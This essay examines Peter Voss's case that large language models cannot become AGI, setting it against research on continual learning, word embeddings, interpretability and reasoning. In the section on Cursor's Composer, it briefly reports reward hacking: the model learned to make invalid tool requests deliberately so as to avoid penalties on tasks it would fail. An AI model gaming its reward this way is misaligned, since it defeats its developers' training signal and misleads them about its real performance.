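# Peter Voss's critique of large language models and his case for Cognitive AI

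## Peter Voss, his definition of AGI and the three waves of AI

Peter Voss is a software entrepreneur who has run AI companies since 2001 and now heads Aigo.ai. He argues that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, cannot develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, a machine with the general mental abilities of a person. Voss is one of three people often credited with the term AGI. He thinks such machines are feasible and worth building, but he wants to build them with Cognitive AI, meaning systems designed from a theory of human cognition, instead of what he calls Statistical AI (deep learning and the generative models that grew out of it).

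### From business software to AGI

Voss started as an electronics engineer, moved into software, and built a company around a business-management package. The company began in a garage and went public within seven years. In Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, a 2026 interview, he traces his interest in intelligence to his frustration that the package gave an error message or crashed whenever the programmer had failed to foresee something. After leaving the company, he spent five years studying the theory of knowledge, child development, IQ tests and earlier AI research, and by the end he had a design for a thinking machine.

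Voss founded his first AI company in 2001 to turn the design into code. Since then he has alternated between development and sales. One spin-off, Smart Action, automated call-centre calls. Aigo.ai followed, with another round of development and then sales. About eighteen months before the 2026 interview, Aigo put its commercial business on hold to work only on AGI.

The term "AGI" came out of a search for a book title in 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on human-level AI provisionally called "Real AI". Voss, a contributor, recalls brainstorming alternatives with Goertzel and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Voss liked "general" because psychologists write *g* for the general factor that IQ tests measure. Goertzel's account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* is a little different. He says he emailed friends for suggestions and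 Legg came up with the phrase. He doesn't mention Voss, and he adds that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term in 1997. Voss was clearly among the first to use it in its present sense. His chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), went online that August with "AGI" in its subtitle.

### How an LLM learns

An LLM is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, poorly at first. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. John Launchbury, then an office director at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, described the same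 process for image recognition, repeated 50,000 or 100,000 times, in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Leading LLMs train on trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason.

After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A user's question goes into the context window, the text the model can take into account at once, and the model computes its answer piece by piece from that text and the weights. Facts that come up in the conversation are added to the window but don't change the weights. Voss calls such a model "frozen" or "read-only", and much of his case depends on this feature.

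### What Voss means by AGI

In *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, Voss defines AGI as a computer system that can learn by itself, incrementally and in real time, to reliably do any cognitive task that a competent human can. These tasks include solving novel problems and discovering new knowledge. The definition does not require physical skill. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes a "Helen-Hawking" model, named after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, with human-level thought but limited senses and dexterity.

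This definition covers how a system acquires its abilities as well as what it can do. A model that did every desk job flawlessly, but had learned its skills through months of training on a fixed body of data, would not meet it. Voss concedes that the validity of his claim about LLMs "hinges on the definition". He also says that the wording matches what the three had in mind in 2002. His own chapter from that year supports this for his own view, since it defines general intelligence by the ability to acquire knowledge and skills rather than by already having them. Goertzel remembers the book's subject more loosely, as powerful AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, and does not mention learning in real time.

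Voss's practical test is more neutral. He told Boom Room that a system is an AGI if it can learn and carry out a new task as easily as a human can. His example is a new call centre employee, who reads the manuals, listens to some calls, gets a few instructions and starts answering the phone, and who knows when to look something up or fetch a supervisor. Voss says LLMs fall dramatically short because they need heavy preparation by engineers before they can do such work and are still unreliable afterwards.

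A model with frozen weights could pass the call-centre test but fail the definition. To pass, it could keep the manuals and its notes in its context window, as long as it did the job as well as the new employee. Some of the disagreement over Voss's argument depends on whether one cares about the test or the definition.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Voss's definition rests on a distinction he has drawn for more than twenty years between external intelligence, which belongs to the programmer, and internal intelligence, which belongs to the system. His standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers worked out which algorithms would produce good chess, and the machine executed them. It could not play checkers or work out how to learn the game. Voss says most of AI went this way after the field's founders, who had hoped to build thinking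 machines within a few years, found the problem much harder than expected. Researchers turned to one task at a time, and the field became "narrow AI", though it was still called AI.

The distinction fits Deep Blue well but LLMs less neatly, since nobody writes the rules by which an LLM translates a letter or debugs a program; those abilities emerge from training. Voss himself granted in March 2024, on the Intel podcast InTechnology, that ChatGPT has a much broader range than the older systems. The charge still applies to LLMs in that people choose the training data, write the prompts, check the answers and build the next model when the old one goes out of date, but it is weaker than the charge against Deep Blue and a matter of degree.

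*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, a short position paper that reports no experiments, uses the distinction to explain slow progress toward AGI. It argues that no project has combined the right theory with enough money. The rest of its explanation is mostly about incentives. Few researchers work directly on AGI, academics need publications, and companies need impressive demonstrations. The field's leading experts also come from statistics, mathematics and formal logic, which Voss and his co-author think makes it hard for them to see what cognition requires.

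Even a project aimed at AGI can fall into what the paper calls the "Narrow AI trap". Under pressure to show results, a team finds it quicker to solve the problem with its own ingenuity than to build a system that could solve it unaided, so the benchmark score rises without any gain in general ability. Voss has faced this pressure himself. He says that the backers of his call-centre business did not share his aim of reaching AGI, and that investors in his next company wanted products on sale soon.

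The paper adds that early AGI systems will "by definition" do very poorly on existing benchmarks. This may be true, but it also conveniently excuses Cognitive AI in advance from the tests on which LLMs have done best. If existing benchmarks are unfair to an early AGI, its builders should offer another measurement, and the call-centre test is the obvious candidate.

### DARPA's three waves

Voss presents Cognitive AI as the "third wave" of AI, a phrase he takes from DARPA. In Technica Curiosa, Launchbury described the first wave as handcrafted knowledge, in which experts write down the rules of a field and a computer reasons from them, as tax software does with the tax code. Such systems reason well within their rules, but they do not learn and they work poorly in the natural world. When DARPA challenged teams to send driverless cars about 150 miles through the desert in 2004, no car got further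 than eight miles, partly because the vision systems could not distinguish shadows from rocks. A year later, five cars finished. The big change was that the teams had begun to handle information probabilistically.

The second wave was statistical learning, which Launchbury summed up as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". For example, an image classifier that had recognised a panda labelled the image a gibbon with 99% confidence after an engineer added a distortion invisible to people.

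Launchbury called the third wave "contextual adaptation". Third-wave systems would build explanatory models of the things they deal with. Such a system could cite fur, ears and paws as reasons for labeling a picture a cat, whereas a second-wave system could report only that "cat" was the most probable label. A third-wave system could also learn from very few examples. With a model of how a hand moves when it writes, it might need only one or two examples of a numeral instead of 50,000.

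In *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, an undated essay, Voss writes that "DARPA calls Cognitive AI the Third (and final) Wave of AI." Launchbury's article doesn't use the term "Cognitive AI" or describe any wave as final, and Arati Prabhakar's *Powerful But Limited*, slides from her term as DARPA's director, refers to three waves "(so far)". Voss is more careful in the 2023 paper, which describes the third wave's aims and then fairly presents cognitive architectures, designs that specify how the memory, learning, reasoning and control parts of a mind work together, as "an obvious candidate" for meeting them, whereas the essay presents that candidate as DARPA's own choice.

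DARPA shared much of Voss's diagnosis. When it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion, DARPA (2018) complained that second-wave systems depend on large amounts of high-quality training data, do not adapt to changing conditions and cannot explain their results. Prabhakar's slides list continuous learning among third-wave technologies. But the agency did not pick one architecture, and AGI was not its stated goal; Launchbury opened by distancing DARPA from talk of machines that overtake humanity. The agency also still saw value in the second wave. DARPA's Peter Highnam, quoted in DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, said that "there's a lot more to do" there, and two of AI Next's three thrusts were to make second-wave systems more robust and to apply them more widely. Launchbury expected progress from combining the first two waves.

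There are two further reasons not to rely on DARPA's authority here. Launchbury was writing in 2017, before the LLMs that Voss now criticises existed, so he was not judging them when he wrote that second-wave systems have "minimal capability to reason". He also warned about systems that keep learning in use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the Twitter users it talked to, began to produce offensive messages, and Microsoft had to take it down within 24 hours. Any system that learns in real time, including Voss's, needs some way to decide what not to learn.

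### The critique before and after ChatGPT

Voss's objections predate LLMs. In the 2002 chapter he complained that many AI systems learned only in batches and could not adapt beyond their training data without retraining, and he regretted the field's "overwhelming focus on back-propagation". In a June 2018 interview, CXOTalk's *Artificial General Intelligence, Conversational AI, and Blockchain*, he criticized deep learning, describing its models as built "in the factory" and read-only from then on. In a talk for the analyst firm KuppingerCole, from around 2020, he criticized chatbots and voice assistants that could not remember what a customer had said two seconds earlier. The two papers of 2023 applied the same objections to LLMs. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* explained the problems, and *Concepts is All You Need* described an architecture meant to solve them. In essays and interviews from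 2024 on, Voss repeats the case in more detail and with more impatience.

This continuity counts in Voss's favour, since it shows he did not invent the argument to explain away a competitor's success. It also means the argument can be checked against later events, and one of his claims held up poorly. In the 2018 interview, Voss said it was by then "pretty universally accepted" that deep learning by itself could not handle a meaningful, ongoing conversation. ChatGPT appeared less than five years later. Voss had in mind conversations in which the system gets to know a person over months, and for those an LLM still relies on memory stored outside its weights. Even so, his statement would have led few readers in 2018 to expect what deep learning went on to do.

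Voss's core objection to LLMs has not changed, but in *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI* he calls the best ones "quite amazing" and says nobody foresaw that scaling up would yield so much apparent intelligence. He said on InTechnology that one of his biggest worries had been how to give an AGI the common-sense knowledge that would take thousands of person-years to teach by hand. He now sees a use for LLMs here, because the AGI could question several of them and cross-check the answers.

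Voss has remained optimistic about AGI. He believes that with enough money it could have been built twenty years ago. He imagines an AGI that teaches itself to be a cancer researcher and is then copied a million times. He also imagines much cheaper goods and services, and a personal assistant that its user owns.

### The argument in four premises

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* lists twelve abilities that AGI needs, including planning, unlearning and selective attention. In the 2026 interview, Voss reduces human intelligence to three abilities: learning in real time from limited data, forming abstract concepts, and metacognition, which is monitoring and directing one's own thinking. He adds that concepts must be grounded, or connected to the features of the real things they stand for, a condition that dates back to 2002.

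His case can be set out in four steps. The first three, if true, rule out LLMs as a path to AGI. Only the fourth supports the claim that Cognitive AI is a better path, and it needs its own evidence.

1. AGI requires real-time learning, grounded concepts and metacognition. The first of these is part of Voss's definition; for the other two he appeals to what makes human intelligence powerful.
2. LLMs lack all three.
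3. The lack cannot be repaired, because it follows from the way LLMs are built and trained. Voss has said what would change his mind about the path to AGI: a method for training a model in bulk and afterwards updating the model itself in real time.
4. Cognitive AI can supply what is missing. Voss says that his company's design, INSA (Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture), has already solved the main technical problems.

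## The claim that LLMs cannot learn in real time

Voss blames the "read-only" state of LLMs on the way developers train them. He argues that backpropagation needs all the core training data in advance, so "the core model cannot be updated incrementally in real time." The model falls behind as the world changes, until its developers discard it and train another.

Voss's claim that LLMs cannot learn in real time is mostly right about the LLMs people use today, and many LLM researchers agree. But it is wrong as a claim about what is possible for LLMs. His conclusion that LLMs are a dead end depends on this stronger claim, because if engineers could remove the limitation, LLMs would only be unfinished.

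### Four remedies and why Voss rejects them

One way to give a trained model new information is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected body of material. Voss says this only biases the model's responses in a limited way, for instance by suppressing unwanted wording, and that too much of it causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. He told InTechnology that one can do "a little bit of fine tuning" at the output layer but cannot update the core. His worry about forgetting is well founded, but he understates the technique, since fine-tuning can change every weight in the network.

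Another remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and puts relevant passages into the context window. Voss objects that this does not change the model's own knowledge, and that storing and finding the passages adds statistical errors.

Developers have also made context windows much longer. Voss replies that material in the window is not properly integrated or structured, so the model cannot use it reliably, and that long contexts are slow and expensive. Elsewhere he says that the model re-processes the whole history for every word it produces. Most systems store their intermediate results for earlier text instead of recomputing them, but they still use those results to produce each new word, so the computation per word grows with the length of the text.

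Finally, there is web search, which Voss finds very useful when good pages exist. He considers it "essentially just intelligent search".

Voss objects that fine-tuning damages the model, and that databases, long contexts and web search leave the model itself unchanged. The damage from fine-tuning is a technical problem on which researchers have made measurable progress. His objection to the other methods is partly a dispute about what should count as learning.

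### One example is enough to change the weights

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has no minimum amount of data. Its rule is

θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ stands for the weights, L for the error on the examples at hand, ∇L for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The rule works for a million examples or for one. Developers prefer large batches because they make good use of the hardware and give a steadier signal.

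Suppose a tiny model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With weights (0.5, 0.5), it correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). It then has to learn to output 0 for the input (1, 0), where it outputs 0.5. If the error is half the squared difference between its output and the correct one, the gradient is (0.5, 0), and one step with learning rate η = 1 changes the weights to (0, 0.5). The model has learned the new answer from a single example, but its output for (1, 1) has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

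This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. Both answers depend on the first weight, so correcting one makes the other wrong. The forgetting was avoidable, because weights of (0, 1) give both answers correctly, and rehearsal moves the model toward them. If training alternates between the two examples, using η = 0.5 for the old one, the error on the old example, measured after each step on the new one, halves from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and so on.

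Developers of LLMs rehearse too, by mixing old data with new, which shows that they do not need all the data in advance. But rehearsal takes a lot of compute. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the more experience a model accumulates, the more it has to rehearse, and that a modern LLM has been through several rounds of training and needs to preserve the effects of them all.

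Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), is no great admirer of LLMs. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", using the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. His proposed cure builds on the same method that Voss blames for the problem. Sutton has a stake in this, since he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

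### Updating a model after training

If forgetting happens because new and old knowledge share weights, one solution is to change only the weights that the old knowledge hardly uses. Lin and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one middle layer with a memory of a million slots, of which the model looks up only a small number for each word or word fragment. When a new fact arrives, their method gives each slot a score:

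score = (share of the new fact's look-ups that go to this slot) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 in the main experiments), and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that every batch used scores zero, because log 1 = 0, so the method does not train it. It trains only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the test on single facts).

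The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and measured how its score changed on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well.

This comes close to learning one experience at a time, although the model saw each fact in a batch of paraphrases rather than once. The 11% loss is still large, since a person who learns a thousand pieces of trivia does not lose a tenth of their general knowledge. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to already pretrained models and found minimal forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning taught the models little and badly damaged their performance on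 school-level maths problems.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own study notes. Given a passage, the model generates a list of implications, trains on them, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to better answers. On questions about single passages, the 7-billion-weight model scored 32.7% before any update, and training on the raw passage raised this only to 33.5%. Training on notes the model wrote before reinforcement learning raised the score to 39.7%. With notes it wrote after reinforcement learning, the score was 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

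The updates last, but they interfere with one another. As SEAL learned from a stream of passages, its performance on earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The method is also slow to train because testing each candidate set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds of fine-tuning and evaluation.

Test-time training has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model keeps predicting the next word of the text it is reading and adjusts its weights as it does so, which compresses the text into the weights. Earlier training prepares it to learn well in this way. With a context of 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it ran 2.7 times faster than a standard model that attends to the full text. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports a version with up to 1.3 billion weights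 that found a hidden passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those it had trained on. The weights do change in real time, but Zweiger and colleagues describe the change as temporary, so the technique works as a better short-term memory and the model does not retain what it learns from one day to the next.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) want to fill the gap between short-term and permanent memory. They largely accept Voss's diagnosis. They describe LLMs as "largely static" after deployment and compare them to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. On their analysis, a standard LLM has one component that adapts to every new word and another that never changes after training. Their model, Hope, has components that update at a range of speeds. The fast ones pick up new material but hold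 it briefly, while the slow ones keep it for longer and can help restore what the fast ones have lost. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning new languages and answering questions about new documents.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less", according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 overview by the AI news outlet Transformer. In his view, human-level learning would require a system to keep its old memories, collect its own training data from new experiences, and work out what problem it is trying to solve. None of these experiments shows learning of that kind. Behrouz also said he doubted that the work was enough for continual learning.

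### What happens in deployed models

As of December 2026, no lab has announced a frontier model that updates its weights while in use. Labs freeze the weights partly by choice. If a public chatbot updated itself after every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, much as happened with Tay. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, adds that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning.

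The nearest commercial exception is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights, then tests and releases the result. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparative test with users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

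Composer doesn't meet Voss's standard for real-time learning. It learns from large batches, every user gets the same update, and engineers decide what counts as a reward. But it shows that a company can keep correcting a model based on its use without taking months to build a replacement. It also shows why engineers stay involved. At one stage, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing.

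### What a frozen model can still learn

A model with fixed weights can also learn within a session. The strongest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an AI agent in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The agent must explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes independent tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the organisation ARC Prize. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

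The AGI Society published this assessment in September 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither defined AGI. The AGI Society replied that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and ARC Prize itself warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

The result still counts against Voss's claim, because learning how an unfamiliar world works, from little experience and without a teacher, is very close to what he says LLMs cannot do. The gap between the two scores also gives him some support, because the weights were the same in both set-ups and much of Astra's success depended on keeping its earlier reasoning.

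Developers make up for this between sessions by storing notes in files. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could make a model function as if it were learning on the job, even without a breakthrough in updating weights. At the end of a session, an agent writes down what it found out, and it reads the notes at the start of the next one.

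Voss's definition asks for "a computer system" that learns incrementally and in real time, and a model together with its notes is a computer system. If it can do something today because of what it wrote down yesterday, the system has learned. Voss's complaint that the core model stays the same adds to his definition a condition about where the knowledge must be kept.

Voss's better reply is that a system must integrate new knowledge with what it already knows. Someone who learns that a supplier has gone bankrupt will think differently about next month's deliveries, the unpaid invoice and the rival who now has less competition. A model with the bankruptcy in its notes can draw the same conclusions, but only if the relevant notes are in its context window when they are needed. However, changing the weights does not guarantee integration either. In the SEAL experiment, training directly on a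 passage hardly improved the model's answers about it. So it seems better to judge a system by what it can do after receiving new information than by whether its weights changed.

On that measure, notes work well for facts, rules and procedures, but probably less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities hold these models back at work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". A good editor absorbs a client's taste over months of small corrections, and it is hard to see how anyone could write all of that down. Patel also says a key difference between people and current AI is how quickly people master new video games. This seems to conflict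 with the ARC-AGI-3 result, unless he means longer and richer games.

Voss's objection still has force mainly for long-term learning. An LLM agent can learn a new task in an afternoon, but it is much less certain that it would keep getting better at the job for a year, as a human employee would. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this.

### A few million words and 20 watts

Voss also argues that LLMs learn inefficiently. He writes that leading models train on 10 trillion words or more, while a child learns language and reasoning from a few million words with "a 20 watt brain, not 20 giga-watts".

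His figure for the models is reasonable, but his figure for the child is low. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, caps its main track at 100 million words, about what a child has heard by the early teens. That is almost 8 million words a year, so a child hears "a few million" in some months. Even compared with the larger number, the LLM uses about 100,000 times as many words, although a word count leaves out what children see, touch and do.

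The BabyLM results do show that learning language itself takes far less text than LLMs consume. The organisers of the first challenge, in 2023, reported that the winning models did better on tests of grammar and language understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. The winners were neural networks trained with backpropagation, so the method does not need trillions of words to learn grammar. But they were small, specialised models that could not write software or prove theorems, and nobody has trained a general-purpose assistant on so little text.

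The energy comparison is much weaker. Twenty watts is a standard estimate for one brain, but Voss gives no source for the twenty gigawatts, which is about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors and far more than any publicly known training run draws. He also compares power, which is a rate, without saying how long the brain or the LLM uses it.

Voss's figures imply that LLMs use a billion times as much energy as a brain, but a rough calculation suggests that 62,000 times is fairer, which is still a huge disadvantage. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, while a training run that drew 100 megawatts for three months would use about 216 million. Unlike a brain, a trained model can also be copied, so many people can share the result of one training run. Spread over a million users, the training energy is 216 kilowatt-hours each, about what a brain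 uses in fifteen months, plus the energy needed to run the model.

LLM training is getting more efficient, too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold. Patel attributes the data gains mainly to better filtering and synthetic text. Voss lists a focus on data quality rather than quantity as an advantage of Cognitive AI, but LLM developers have evidently benefited from it too.

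Data efficiency still matters, because a system that needs thousands of examples cannot learn a customer's preference from one message. Lin and colleagues also note that training on such a small, narrow set of data makes forgetting more likely. But inefficiency is a matter of how many resources learning takes, so it can't show that LLMs will never reach AGI.

### What would change Voss's mind

Voss deserves credit for naming a development that would count against his view. He told InTechnology that real-time updating of a bulk-trained model would change his mind "about the path we might take to AGI."

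Researchers have already met this condition in its literal sense, on a small scale. Lin and colleagues trained a model in bulk and then updated it one fact at a time, with most of its other knowledge intact. Voss could fairly answer that he meant something more useful than a 1.3-billion-weight model that memorises trivia. A convincing demonstration would need a leading model that kept learning for months, picked up skills as well as facts, selected what to retain without human help, and did not get worse at everything else.

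The field is still some way from continual learning, and estimates of how far vary. Transformer quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying it is "three or four or five" big papers away. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With less than a month of the year left, no lab has publicly shown a frontier model that learns continually.

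## The claims about concepts, reasoning and reliability

Voss thinks an LLM that learned continually would still fall short of AGI. He told InTechnology that the way LLMs form concepts is a separate limitation and "not fixable". He also argues that they reason poorly and cannot monitor their own thinking, so a human always has to check their work. Of these claims, the one about reasoning has held up worst and his worry about reliability has held up best, although his arithmetic exaggerates the problem.

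### Dog, cat and puppy

LLMs represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Voss accepts this approach, and *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes all human knowledge as vectors and the relations between them. Voss and Jovanović object to what the numbers in an LLM stand for. They think a good representation of a bouncing ball would use numbers for real features, such as the speed and frequency of the bounce. In an LLM, the numbers reflect which words occur together in the training text or help to predict it. Voss and Jovanović add that every vector in an LLM has the same length, however simple or complex the concept, and that the vectors don't change while the model is in use.

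Voss gave InTechnology an example from word2vec, a method Google researchers published in 2013 for turning words into vectors. He said it puts "dog" closer to "cat" than to "puppy" because "dog" and "cat" appear together more often in texts, whereas people see dogs and puppies as more closely related. He warned that the example might not explain his point exactly.

For the best-known word2vec vectors, which Google trained on about 100 billion words of news, the example is wrong. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

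similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With Google's vectors, "dog" scores about 0.81 with "puppy" and 0.76 with "cat". Voss described "cat" as closer to "dog", and some other vectors do give that order, including those from GloVe, a similar method from Stanford, when trained on Wikipedia and newswire.

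Voss's explanation is also slightly inaccurate. Word2vec gives two words similar vectors when they appear near similar words, even if they never appear together. For example, "dog" and "cat" both appear near "vet", "fur" and "owner". The vectors therefore reflect facts about real animals as well as facts about what people like to write about, and it is fair to criticize word2vec for mixing the two.

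It is a weaker criticism of LLMs. Word2vec has one vector for "mouse", whether the mouse is eating cheese or plugged into a computer. An LLM also starts with one stored vector per word, but each layer of the network then adds information from the surrounding text. In simplified form:

new vector = old vector + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Each v is information from one word in the context, and each a is the weight the model gives it. After a few layers, the animal and the device have different vectors. So Voss and Jovanović are right that the stored numbers stay fixed, but the vectors the model computes with change from sentence to sentence.

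The fixed length of the vectors also matters less than it seems, because a complicated idea usually takes more words to express and the model has a vector for each word at every layer. Voss and Jovanović say that fixed length hampers learning and reasoning, but they offer no experiment to show it.

### Concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look for concepts inside an LLM. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) broke down the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", patterns that each tend to correspond to one recognisable idea. They also traced how the features influence one another.

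When the team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, and other features to pick a word in the right language. When the team replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym of "small". In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the team swapped in features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

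These features emerged from a network trained mainly to predict text, yet they carry over from one language to another and take part in inference, which is much of what Voss wants concepts to do. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The study also doesn't show that the model's idea of smallness connects to small things rather than to descriptions of them. Tests with images are better evidence on grounding, and their results support Voss more.

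### The invariant subspace problem

In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Voss and Jovanović wrote that LLMs "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" because of their "correlational nature". Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards working that leads to correct answers, and the model learns to try an approach, find the mistake and start again. The word "correlational" describes text prediction fairly well but not this later training.

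Mathematics is a good test of the claim, because one false step can invalidate a proof. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution by an internal Claude model to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every complex linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space has an eigenvector, a vector that the transformation only multiplies by a number. The line through that vector therefore stays in place. For example, turning (x, y) into (−y, x) rotates the plane by 90 degrees and seems to move every line. With complex numbers, however, the same rule turns (1, −i) into (i, 1), which is i times the original. A line like this is an invariant subspace, and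 mathematicians use such subspaces to split a complicated transformation into simpler pieces.

An operator on an infinite-dimensional space may have no eigenvector. The shift, which turns (x₁, x₂, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), has none. It still has an invariant subspace, the set of sequences that begin with 0, because it turns each of them into another sequence that begins with 0. The open question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators with none, but only on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles.

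Claude constructed a counterexample on a Hilbert space from small linked blocks that move vectors around so thoroughly that no smaller closed subspace stays in place. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, reports that the auditors rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement matched the real problem, not an easier one. When they removed the condition that the subspace must be closed, which makes the statement false, the proof failed, as it should.

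This refutes the claim that a system trained on correlations cannot reason soundly about hard problems. Claude could not have copied the answer, since nobody had found it, and two 2023 preprints had claimed the opposite. Claude also came up with the operator and the argument itself. Voss could reply that the proof checkers supplied the rigour, but a checker can only accept or reject a proof.

The word "robust" is harder to dismiss, because a published proof shows that a model succeeded once but not how often it failed first. In mathematics a computer can reject the failed attempts, but most work has no such automatic check.

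### Coffee mugs and neon signs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

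The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time across a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Small random errors would produce about this drop, since four independent answers at 97% are all correct 89% of the time. These models got at least one of four attempts right in every family, so they mostly had the ability but didn't use it consistently. They would look somewhat better on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

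*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, revealed consistent weaknesses in the models tested. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on these questions than on text. This gives some support to Voss's point about grounding. He told InTechnology that some form of vision is essential for grounding a system's experience of the three-dimensional world, and a model that miscounts mugs represents the objects in front of it poorly. The errors may come from the model's vision rather than its concepts, though, and Voss's own "Helen-Hawking" model of AGI allows for weak senses.

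### Does a model know when it doesn't know?

Voss thinks metacognition is central because of his work in South Africa on a test of people's cognitive profiles, designed to avoid cultural bias. He told InTechnology he learned from this work that metacognition was the best single predictor of general intelligence. People who automatically chose the right mental technique for a problem tended to be intelligent overall. He gave no data, and a finding about differences between people may not apply to machines.

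He also uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Voss says that System 2 supervises and corrects a person's thinking, and that LLMs "simply don't have that". Voss and Jovanović add that an AGI needs signals such as surprise, confusion and certainty to guide its thinking.

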